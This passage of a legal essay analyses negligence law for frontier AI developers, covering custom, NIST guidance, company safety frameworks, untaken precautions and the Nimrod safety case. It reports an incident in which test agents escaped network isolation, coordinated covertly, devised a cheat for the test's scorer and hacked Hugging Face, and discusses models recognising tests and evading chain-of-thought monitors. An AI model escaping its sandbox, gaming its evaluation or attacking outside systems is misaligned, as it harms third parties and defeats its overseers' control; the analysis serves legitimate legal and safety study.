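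English law limits deference more mildly. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a two-year-old boy suffered brain damage when his breathing failed in hospital and no doctor came. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. The House of Lords held that experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion, and that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis. It expected judges to do so rarely, and the boy's family lost.

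The court in *Helling* decided for itself which precaution was worth taking. Under *Bolitho*, a judge examines only whether the profession's reasons hold together.

The American Law Institute has since moved away from a custom-based standard even for doctors. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* reports that the Institute's 2024 restatement of medical malpractice law adopts a "reasonable physician" standard, which professional custom informs but does not determine.

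### Treating AI engineers as professionals

Choi suggests that customary care may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care. He uses "AI developers" to mean the people who design, train, test and maintain AI systems, not the companies that employ them. Practices change quickly and vary between applications, so he thinks courts should leave room for different approaches instead of choosing one too early.

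He denies that this would amount to self-regulation. Experts would have to testify about what the industry actually does, which would make its practices more visible. Courts could also impose liability for obviously unacceptable conduct without expert evidence.

Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* goes further by proposing to make AI engineering a licensed profession. Engineers would need licences to build commercial AI products and would develop technical standards together. This is partly meant to give them the standing to refuse an employer's instructions, as a doctor can refuse a hospital manager's. Without such a change, a professional standard fits frontier developers poorly, because executives often make the most important decisions, such as when to release a model.

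A customary standard also requires the industry to have established customs. Choi sees some reason to expect them in AI, since relatively few people build the leading systems and those systems use similar methods. But he notes that software engineers have long tried to define reasonable development practices and remain sharply divided, with little evidence that any one approach is safer.

Frontier developers describe similar uncertainty about their own work. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the science of evaluating models is not developed enough to give "dispositive answers" about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available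 by the time such studies finished.

Doctors disagree too, but they can compare results across many patients, and the experts in *Helling* knew roughly how common glaucoma was. There is no comparable figure for catastrophes caused by AI. There are also so few frontier developers that a "school of thought" might consist of one company's safety team. If three developers tested whether their models would sabotage safety research and two did not, those two could call themselves a respectable minority. Many of the expert witnesses would have worked for the defendant or its rivals.

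The premise is stronger for computer security, where practitioners have decades of experience with real attacks. Anthropic's October 2024 list of planned controls included requiring several people to authorise access to model weights, installing security updates promptly and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. Security specialists could testify about most of these without having studied frontier AI. A professional standard might therefore work tolerably well for the stolen weights but give little guidance on whether a model was too dangerous to release.

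Even for security, ordinary negligence law seems the better choice, because it already lets a developer present evidence of professional practice without treating that evidence as conclusive.

### The NIST framework

Written standards are another possible benchmark. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary, and NIST lets organisations apply it in ways that suit their needs and resources.

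Kierans and colleagues argue that such standards already carry legal force through negligence law. Their main example is the suggestion in NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI to "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. They reason that courts give more weight to reasonable practice than to common practice, and that a court would probably regard NIST's recommendations as reasonable because the agency is even-handed and consulted widely. A developer without a plan to halt would then be in breach of its duty and liable for the damage that followed. Citing a 2024 review, they say that many frontier developers appeared to have no such plan.

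The first part of this argument is sound. A claimant can use a voluntary standard as evidence that a precaution was known and feasible, and a developer can use its compliance as evidence of care.

The conclusion goes too far. A suggested action in a voluntary document does not define the legal duty, and Kierans and colleagues concede elsewhere that such standards are not automatically binding. They also say that companies committed to following NIST's standards, but the 2023 White House commitment they quote was only to join a forum for developing and adopting shared standards, with NIST's framework as an example.

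The neighbours would also have to show that the missing plan caused their injury. A plan to halt development would not by itself have stopped thieves from copying the weights of a finished model, so the neighbours would have to show that the developer should have used the plan before the theft.

The framework is also too general to settle many disputes, because each organisation decides how much risk management it needs from its own risk tolerance. A developer could write a plan to halt, set the threshold so high that it would never apply, and still claim to have followed the recommendation. Choi similarly criticises NIST for leaving the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and NIST acknowledges a lack of consensus about how to measure the risks.

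### Company safety frameworks as custom

The companies' own safety frameworks are more specific. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies have installed filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

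A claimant could therefore argue that it is now customary to have a safety framework and to test for certain dangers before release. A frontier developer that did neither would have trouble defending itself. But most disputes will concern a particular precaution, and the common practice of publishing frameworks does not show that developers agree on the data cap.

In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard behind them so that it no longer covered "sophisticated insiders". According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic did this because it thought that large-scale misuse of biological knowledge was more likely to come from a trick that defeats a model's safeguards than from theft of the weights, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft.

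That may have been a sensible judgement about biological weapons. But if an employee helped steal the weights used against the chemical plant, the developer could not show that it had guarded reasonably against insiders just by proving that it met this standard.

Custom is also what companies do in practice, so a published framework is evidence of custom only if the company follows it. A claimant may need internal records to find out whether it does.

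### When practice weakens

The rule in *The T.J. Hooper* matters most if a whole industry lowers its precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one frontier developer's irresponsible practices could have a "contagion effect", because competition weakens other developers' incentives to be careful. Anthropic cited a version of this concern as its reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

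According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

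The two lists can differ greatly. One threshold covers models that could significantly help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model argue strongly that it would not make attacks with these weapons significantly more likely. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to share policy recommendations with governments.

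An appendix sets out when competitors' conduct would change what Anthropic does. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could achieve in one year what would take two at the 2018–2024 rate of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
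| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when competitors are close behind and have weak protections, which is when an industry's standards are most likely to fall. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The July version, 3.4, still lists the appendix in its contents.

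The rewrite weakened Anthropic's promise about future models. It kept the protections on existing models, which Anthropic promised to maintain or improve, and added regular public risk reports, some of which receive outside review.

If courts treated custom as conclusive, changes in industry practice could reduce the legal duty. Suppose five developers all promised to pause at a certain danger level, then dropped the promise one after another. A developer that then released a dangerous model would by definition have acted with reasonable care, because it had done what the others did. If each developer also matched its precautions to its competitors', nothing in the system would stop precautions from weakening.

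Industry custom is only evidence of reasonable care, so the jury can still consider whether the benefits of a delay would have outweighed its burden. It can also consider the earlier promises to pause, which suggest that the companies once thought a pause was feasible. These promises are weaker evidence than the radios on the other tugs, because a promise does not show how great the burden of a pause would be.

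Anthropic's list of industry recommendations could help a claimant too, because it records what the company thought would keep catastrophic risk reliably low. The company could reply that the recommendations were meant for the whole industry and that acting alone would achieve less. The Hand formula allows this argument, but the developer needs evidence of how much less risk the precaution would have removed if adopted alone, and can't rely only on showing that its competitors were also careless.

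### Breaking one's own rules

Suppose the developer of the stolen model had an internal rule that capped outgoing data, and its engineers had turned the cap off to speed up a project. The neighbours' lawyers would centre their case on that rule. In *Negligence & AI*, a guide for companies, defence lawyer Och (2026) warns that claimants may use internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard of care. Claimants can present a commitment to best practice as a duty the company imposed on itself and then failed to meet.

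Courts generally let juries consider a company's own rules, but breaking one is not automatically negligent. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors they could treat the store's manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, because a company may write rules that exceed ordinary care or that have nothing to do with safety, such as rules for keeping a shop attractive. A public promise sometimes creates a separate duty, usually because someone relied on it, but the plant's neighbours had probably never read the developer's policies.

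The value of the evidence depends on why the developer wrote the rule. If it adopted the cap because its engineers had warned that thieves could copy the weights in a day, the rule shows that the developer knew about the danger and could take the precaution. Switching the cap off would then be strong evidence of negligence. Missing a deadline may prove much less. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days past the three-month limit in its policy. A claimant would struggle to show that those three days caused an injury.

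Even so, this use of internal rules can discourage companies from writing ambitious ones. Imagine two developers that operate without a data cap and lose their weights to thieves. Only one had a written rule requiring the cap. Their precautions were identical, but the claimant suing that developer can show the jury the rule, while the claimant suing the other must rely on experts and on what other companies do. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a weaker rule, or none. Och advises companies to keep their policies, make them realistic, and show that they follow them.

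Anthropic's policy has become more flexible over time, but that does not show that fear of lawsuits caused the change. After the late tests, Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. In the 2026 version, it describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It cited competition, uncertain tests and the difficulty of meeting the highest security levels alone.

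Jurors may treat a developer's own written rules as the legal standard of care. Judges can reduce this problem by explaining that a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires. A developer that writes no rules is still at risk, because if its competitors have written rules to address a known danger, a claimant can cite those rules against it.

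## Taking many safety steps and missing the one that mattered

### Naming the untaken precaution

A claimant can use industry custom and a company's own rules to identify a particular step the company should have taken. The claimant must then show that the benefits of this untaken precaution outweighed its burden and that it would probably have prevented the harm.

A negligence claim can fail because the claimant never identifies a precaution the defendant should have taken. In *Grace v. Jordan Marsh Co* (1945), a woman slipped on mud at the entrance to a Boston department store on a rainy afternoon. The trial judge directed a verdict for the store, and Massachusetts's highest court agreed, partly because her proposed evidence did not indicate that the store had omitted any reasonable precaution. She needed to identify something a careful store would have done, such as putting down a mat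 or mopping more often.

The claimant faces a trade-off in choosing which precaution to name. Suppose the stolen model's weights took up 2,000 gigabytes and the developer's staff inspected the servers every ten days.

| Daily cap on outgoing data | Time needed to copy the weights | Likely problem for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gigabytes | 4 days | The thieves might have finished before an inspection |
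| 100 gigabytes | 20 days | None obvious |
| 1 gigabyte | More than 5 years | The developer's engineers could hardly have worked |

The chemical plant's neighbours should therefore name the middle cap. The loosest one imposes little burden but might not have stopped the theft, while the tightest would have stopped it but imposes too great a burden.

The developer's other precautions matter because they affect how much risk was left for the cap to remove. Suppose, as before, that the cap cost $2 million a year and a theft would cause $10 billion of damage. If the developer's existing security left a 1 in 100 chance of theft each year, a cap that halved it would save $50 million a year on average, and reasonable care would require it. If existing security had already reduced the chance to 1 in 10,000, halving it would save only $500,000 a year. The developer could then defend itself successfully,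 but it would have to show how well its other precautions worked rather than how many there were.

### Forty steps and five

Imagine two frontier developers, Alder and Birch. Thieves steal a model from each and use it to attack a chemical plant.

Alder had documented forty safety steps. It tested its model for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, paid outsiders to try to defeat the model's refusals, filtered its training data and published a long system card. Thirty-four of the steps concerned what the model would do for its users. The other six protected the servers, but none limited outgoing data, and the thieves copied the weights in one night.

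Birch had documented five steps, all to protect the weights. It capped outgoing data at 100 gigabytes a day, set an alarm for unusual transfers, required two people to approve access, installed security updates promptly and hired outsiders to simulate attacks. The thieves used a software flaw that nobody had reported and copied the weights in small pieces over three weeks.

Alder's neighbours can point to the data cap as the step Alder missed. Most of the forty steps Alder did take don't help its defence, because thieves who have the weights can remove the model's refusals. Birch's neighbours have to identify a sixth step that Birch should have taken. They might suggest weekly inspections of the servers. If those were cheap and would have revealed the copying, Birch could lose too. If the flaw also let the thieves hide their traces, inspections would have found nothing and the claim would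 fail, even though Birch took only five steps to Alder's forty.

Alder would also avoid liability on this claim if an employee had carried its weights out of the building on a disk. The cap would not have prevented that theft, even if leaving it out was careless.

Alder could object that no company can take every possible precaution, and that someone will always find a missing one after an accident. The neighbours now know how the thieves got in, but Alder had to guard against every route without knowing which one they would use. Suppose there were 200 equally likely routes and a 1 in 100 chance of theft each year. Closing one route would have reduced the annual chance of theft by 1 in 20,000, and the expected harm by $500,000 a year. If closing it cost $2 million, Alder was not negligent to leave it open, even if the thieves used it.

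This defence works against a claimant who names one route among many, but not against one who points to the cap, because thieves who enter by different routes may still have to send the weights out over the same network. If 150 of the 200 routes ended on that network and the cap would have stopped half of those thefts, it would have saved $37.5 million a year.

### Safeguards that fail together

A long list of safeguards can also offer much less protection than it seems to. Suppose five safeguards protect the weights, each fails in 10% of attacks, and an attacker must defeat all five. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail in the same attack is

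0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that all five depend on one assumption, such as that no intruder can obtain a certain administrator's password. If that assumption is false 1% of the time, and all five safeguards fail whenever it is false, the probability becomes

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.01001, or about 1 in 100

The attacker now succeeds about a thousand times as often. Testing the safeguards separately might not reveal the problem. Each could still fail in 10% of attacks, with one percentage point from the shared assumption and nine from its own faults. The developer would have five test reports, each showing that a safeguard stopped 90% of attacks, just as it would if the safeguards were independent.

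Shared weaknesses also change which extra precaution reasonable care requires. Suppose the developer faces one attack a year and a successful one would cause $1 billion of damage. A sixth safeguard that relies on the same password would reduce the expected loss by only about $9,000 a year, while one that fails just as often but does not rely on the password would reduce it by about $9 million. If each cost $1 million a year, reasonable care would require only the safeguard that does not rely on the password.

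Nobody is likely to know the exact probability that an assumption is false, and real safeguards usually share some weaknesses but not others. A developer can still look for a single failure that would disable several safeguards. If it knew such a failure was possible and did nothing about it, a claimant could name an independent safeguard as the untaken precaution, however many safeguards the developer already had.

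### The decision to release a model

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law usually doesn't cover a developer's most important decisions. He thinks developers are liable under present law only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. He compares this with a driver who hits someone with an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil similarly expects courts to examine how a developer tested its model, but not whether it should have trained or released the model at all.

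Weil considers this a serious gap because the safety of advanced AI is an unsolved technical problem. A developer might apply every state-of-the-art safeguard to a model that can help build a biological weapon, and they might still be inadequate. The responsible choice could then be to withhold the model until better safeguards exist. If a court looks only at safeguards, the victims cannot name one that would have worked. Weil thinks a developer would probably escape liability for a large internet scam even if its engineers had known that the model's guardrails were unlikely to work. He proposes strict liability combined with punitive damages.

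Weil is confident about the legal premise. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, says other scholars contest his account of existing law only "on the margin". But the definition of negligence does not exclude a decision to release. The Massachusetts jury instruction *Premises Liability* (2024) defines negligence as doing something a reasonable person would not have done or failing to do something a reasonable person would have done.

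The comparison with driving also has an exception. Courts don't question most decisions to drive, because the risk is the ordinary risk of driving, but they can when the driver knew of a particular danger. A driver who knows that his brakes have failed is negligent to set out at all, however slowly he goes. A developer whose engineers have reported that a model's guardrails do not hold is in a similar position.

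A developer also usually has options between full release and no release. It can delay, limit access to customers it has vetted, keep the weights private or withhold one dangerous ability. Each is a specific step with a cost and an effect, so a claimant can name it as an untaken precaution. The $40 million delay discussed earlier is an example.

Weil's objection is stronger when none of these steps would have been enough. The claimant must then argue that the model should not have been available to anyone, and the jury must weigh the harm against the benefits to perhaps millions of users. American courts have usually declined to hold that a whole category of product, such as handguns or cigarettes, is too dangerous to sell. The decision to train a model is even harder to challenge, because the developer may not know what the model can do until after training.

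Ramakrishnan instead proposes a malfunction rule for negligence, which would spare some claimants from naming a precaution the developer should have taken. Product liability has a similar rule, under which a buyer whose new car suddenly loses its steering can sometimes go to trial without identifying the defect. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, if a model behaves much as a human criminal would, or clearly falls short of the safety people are entitled to expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

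Courts already draw such inferences in some ordinary accidents. For example, Drexel University law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the vehicle's data.

Ramakrishnan's rule is only a proposal, and a claimant who reaches a jury can still lose. The rule would also help the plant's neighbours less than the victims of a model that breaks into a computer system on its own, because the stolen model followed the thieves' instructions.

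### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

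On the same day, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate study of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

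Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They looked for ways to trick the program that scored the test. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a universal cheat within four hours. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

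OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access, restricted outgoing traffic, and supplied software through an internal service so that the agents would not need to contact outside sites. A tool monitored for suspicious activity, and staff were on call to respond.

Other safeguards were off or did not cover the test:

- OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.
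- The agents ran without the standard instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses to restrain agents in its products.
- OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work, not on research tests like this one.
- OpenAI added a second, independent layer of network isolation for high-risk work only after the attack.

The safeguards meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another depended partly on the same internal software service, which many tests used. When agents found ways to misuse that service, they could communicate with one another and reach the internet. OpenAI itself concluded that controls must be "multiple, overlapping, and independent".

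### Warnings before the attack

The agents had misused the same service before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The company's own account gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Hacking tests were still running a month later |
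| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the service as a message board and a route into other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
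| 19 July | A monitoring alert showed unusual account activity linked to a hacking test | OpenAI stopped the test and, on 20 July, found evidence linking its agents to the attack |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a weakness that OpenAI had not known about. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

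The evidence for this sequence comes mainly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and took no payment, although they accepted free use of its models. Almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, and their agreed scope excluded both the events in May and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's admissions about missed warnings are fairly credible because they hurt the company, but its claims about which safeguards would have worked deserve more caution.

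### Four possible untaken precautions

A claimant could argue that OpenAI should have left its product safeguards on. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, its standard product instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100, and that the automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it examined. But a test with every safeguard on would not have measured what the models could do without them, and developers need that information to design safeguards. The claimant would have a stronger argument for keeping the automatic reviewer on than for keeping the filters on, because the reviewer might have blocked attacks on real companies while still allowing attacks on the test's own targets.

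Removing the impossible tasks was another possible step. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. But OpenAI could not easily have told an impossible task from a very hard one, and the hardest tasks are the most useful for measuring a stronger model.

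The claimant could also argue that OpenAI should have monitored the agents' reasoning more closely. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI was already monitoring some of its internal coding agents this way. But the alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June responders traced an alert to the test and let the test continue. The claimant would therefore also need to argue for a rule that staff must stop a test when agents cross a security boundary.

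The best candidate for the missed step is probably keeping the hacking tests suspended after 5 July until a barrier that did not depend on the software service separated the agents from the internet. Suppose this would have taken two weeks and cost $5 million, and an intrusion into another company would cause $50 million of damage. The suspension would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of an intrusion by at least 10 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible because agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over the service in June, though not every escape leads to an attack on another company.

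The suspension would also have delayed information that OpenAI uses to make its models safer. That delay would probably have done only modest harm here, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The claimant should specify the independent barrier as well as the pause. If OpenAI had waited two weeks and then restarted the tests with only the repairs it had already made, the agents might have found the same unknown weakness later in July. OpenAI could therefore argue that a pause alone would only have postponed the attack.

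OpenAI cut off outgoing network access for this kind of research after discovering the attack. American courts generally do not let claimants use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, but they may admit it to show that the precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was.

### What OpenAI could have known by 7 July

OpenAI should be judged on what it knew or should have known when it restarted the tests. By 7 July, people at the company had seen agents communicate through the service and reach the internet without permission, and they had evidence of an administrator-level takeover of the service. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. This may explain why OpenAI resumed the tests, but it is a weak legal defence because courts generally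 treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

OpenAI did not know beforehand about the weakness that agents used on 8 July, and it learned only from later reviews that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during training. Nobody appears to have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company to learn about a check that did not exist. One of the outside investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of its kind.

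These discoveries make the attack look more predictable now than it was at the time. But the claimant does not have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the message board's growth or the choice of Hugging Face. The relevant kind of harm is agents escaping a hacking test and entering someone else's computers. OpenAI had built the isolated environment to prevent uncontrolled internet access, and it had already seen that isolation fail.

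The argument is much weaker for May. A few agents leaving notes and reaching the internet might have looked like a fault to repair rather than a reason to suspend all hacking tests. OpenAI's investigation later found that on 26 May, agents in unrelated research had also used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. The company has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack. If someone at OpenAI had noticed the credential use at the time, the case for acting earlier would be stronger.

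A court may never decide whether OpenAI was negligent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he does not plan to sue, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). If Hugging Face did sue, it would have to overcome the limits on negligence claims for purely economic loss, since its main costs probably came from investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. But Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident. Those documents could show who decided to restart the tests on 7 July and what that person knew about the earlier escapes.

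## What safety records prove, and how they are used in court

### Activity, competence and risk

The documents that the attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve could help either side in a later case. A record of safety work can be evidence that a developer did the work, that it did so competently, or that the remaining risk is low. Proof of one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

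Suppose the developer of the stolen model hired outside specialists to attack its servers for a week in March, and they failed to reach the weights. The contract and invoice prove the exercise took place. To show that the exercise was competent, the developer would need the specialists' notes, which might record that they tried thirty routes and started with the same access as an ordinary contractor. Even excellent notes would not prove that a theft was unlikely. Real thieves might spend six months instead of a week, and the developer might have connected a new system to the same servers in April.

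A developer does not have to prove that the risk was low, because competent work can be reasonable care even if the danger turns out to be greater than anyone thought. But to defend leaving out a particular precaution, it will usually also want evidence about the risk, which an invoice does not provide.

### Why a well-run test can say little about danger

Some tests are too small to rule out a serious danger. If testers try 300 times to get a forbidden answer from a model and fail every time, the true success rate could still be 1%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. At that rate, if users made a million similar attempts, about 10,000 would succeed.

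A test will understate what a model can do if the testers give it fewer tools than a determined criminal would. A result may also apply only to the version tested, and developers often change a model or its safeguards afterwards.

A newer problem is that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The models were less likely to break rules secretly when they had noticed this. In one experimental training run, these mentions became more frequent as training went on.

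This can make a model look safer without any change in how it behaves outside tests. Imagine a model that breaks a rule in 5% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it recognises a test. Testers examine two versions of it, with 1,000 runs each:

| Version | Runs in which the model recognises the test | Violations | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 500 | 25 | 2.5% |
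| Later | 900 | 5 | 0.5% |

The developer could truthfully report that violations in the test had fallen by four-fifths, although both versions would break the rule in 5% of real cases. The testers would have run the test and counted the results correctly. To find the error, they would need to check how often the model recognised the test, or compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

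Tests can also overstate risk, because they can provoke behaviour that ordinary use would not. During one test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they were reasoning about how the test was scored.

Developers try to catch hidden misbehaviour by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, but that evidence may be getting weaker. In September 2026, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models. OpenAI says models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also found Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

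Astra may therefore be safer than its predecessor, but a monitoring log with no alerts is weaker evidence of that than it would have been for an earlier model. A developer that produced such a log in court would also need to show how often its monitor caught violations that testers had planted.

### The Nimrod safety case

Safety records could look better than the work behind them long before AI. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

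Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The executive summary of his Review, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design flaws that engineers introduced between about 1969 and 1989.

British military regulations required the aircraft to have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books.

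BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, which concerned the duct that later ignited the fuel, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

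The safety case was good evidence that three organisations had spent years on safety work, but poor evidence that they had done it well and no evidence that the aircraft was safe. It did contain a warning, because anyone who read the entry for H73 would have seen that nobody had finished assessing it.

The Review blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, he added that the crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. He listed twelve faults in military safety cases generally. Among them:

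- authors gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones;
- they argued that the equipment was safe instead of looking for what could make it unsafe;
- auditors examined the process and not the substance;
- nobody used the finished document.

He found similar criticisms in the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

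A better safety case would have saved the aircraft only if someone had also made a physical change, such as protecting the duct or fitting fire suppression in that part of the fuselage. The Review concludes that a careful safety case would have led to the discovery and removal of the danger. That is plausible, but the ministry had another warning in November 2004, when a duct of the same kind ruptured on a different Nimrod, and it left the dangerous design in the fleet.

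Nimrod shows that an elaborate safety case can fail, but one accident does not show how often this happens. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, which Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed in *Nimrod Review*, a statement on its response.

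Researchers disagree about whether safety cases work. Sujan et al. (2016), who cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson among others, point to studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a tool of regulatory oversight. In a review published by the US Chemical Safety Board, Wilkinson objects that one of Leveson's papers gives Nimrod too much attention and that data from the North Sea oil industry do not support her criticism. A lack of evidence that safety cases work also does not show that they fail. A court should therefore examine the contents of a safety case before treating it as proof of care or a sign of box-ticking.

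### Symbolic compliance

Several researchers have studied how companies adopt procedures that look like compliance but may not change what their staff do. In engineering, the MIT Energy Initiative describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

The best-known legal research concerns employment discrimination. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies create equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures partly as symbols of compliance, and that courts come to accept these symbols as actual compliance. In 2011, she and her colleagues tested this on about 1,000 opinions federal judges issued between 1965 and 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to defer to such procedures without examining whether they worked.

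That study measured what judges wrote, not how much discrimination occurred, so it is better evidence about courts than about companies. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued more broadly in 2003 that corporate compliance programmes often do little to prevent misconduct and are largely a show of compliance that reduces a company's liability. She relied on existing research rather than a new study.

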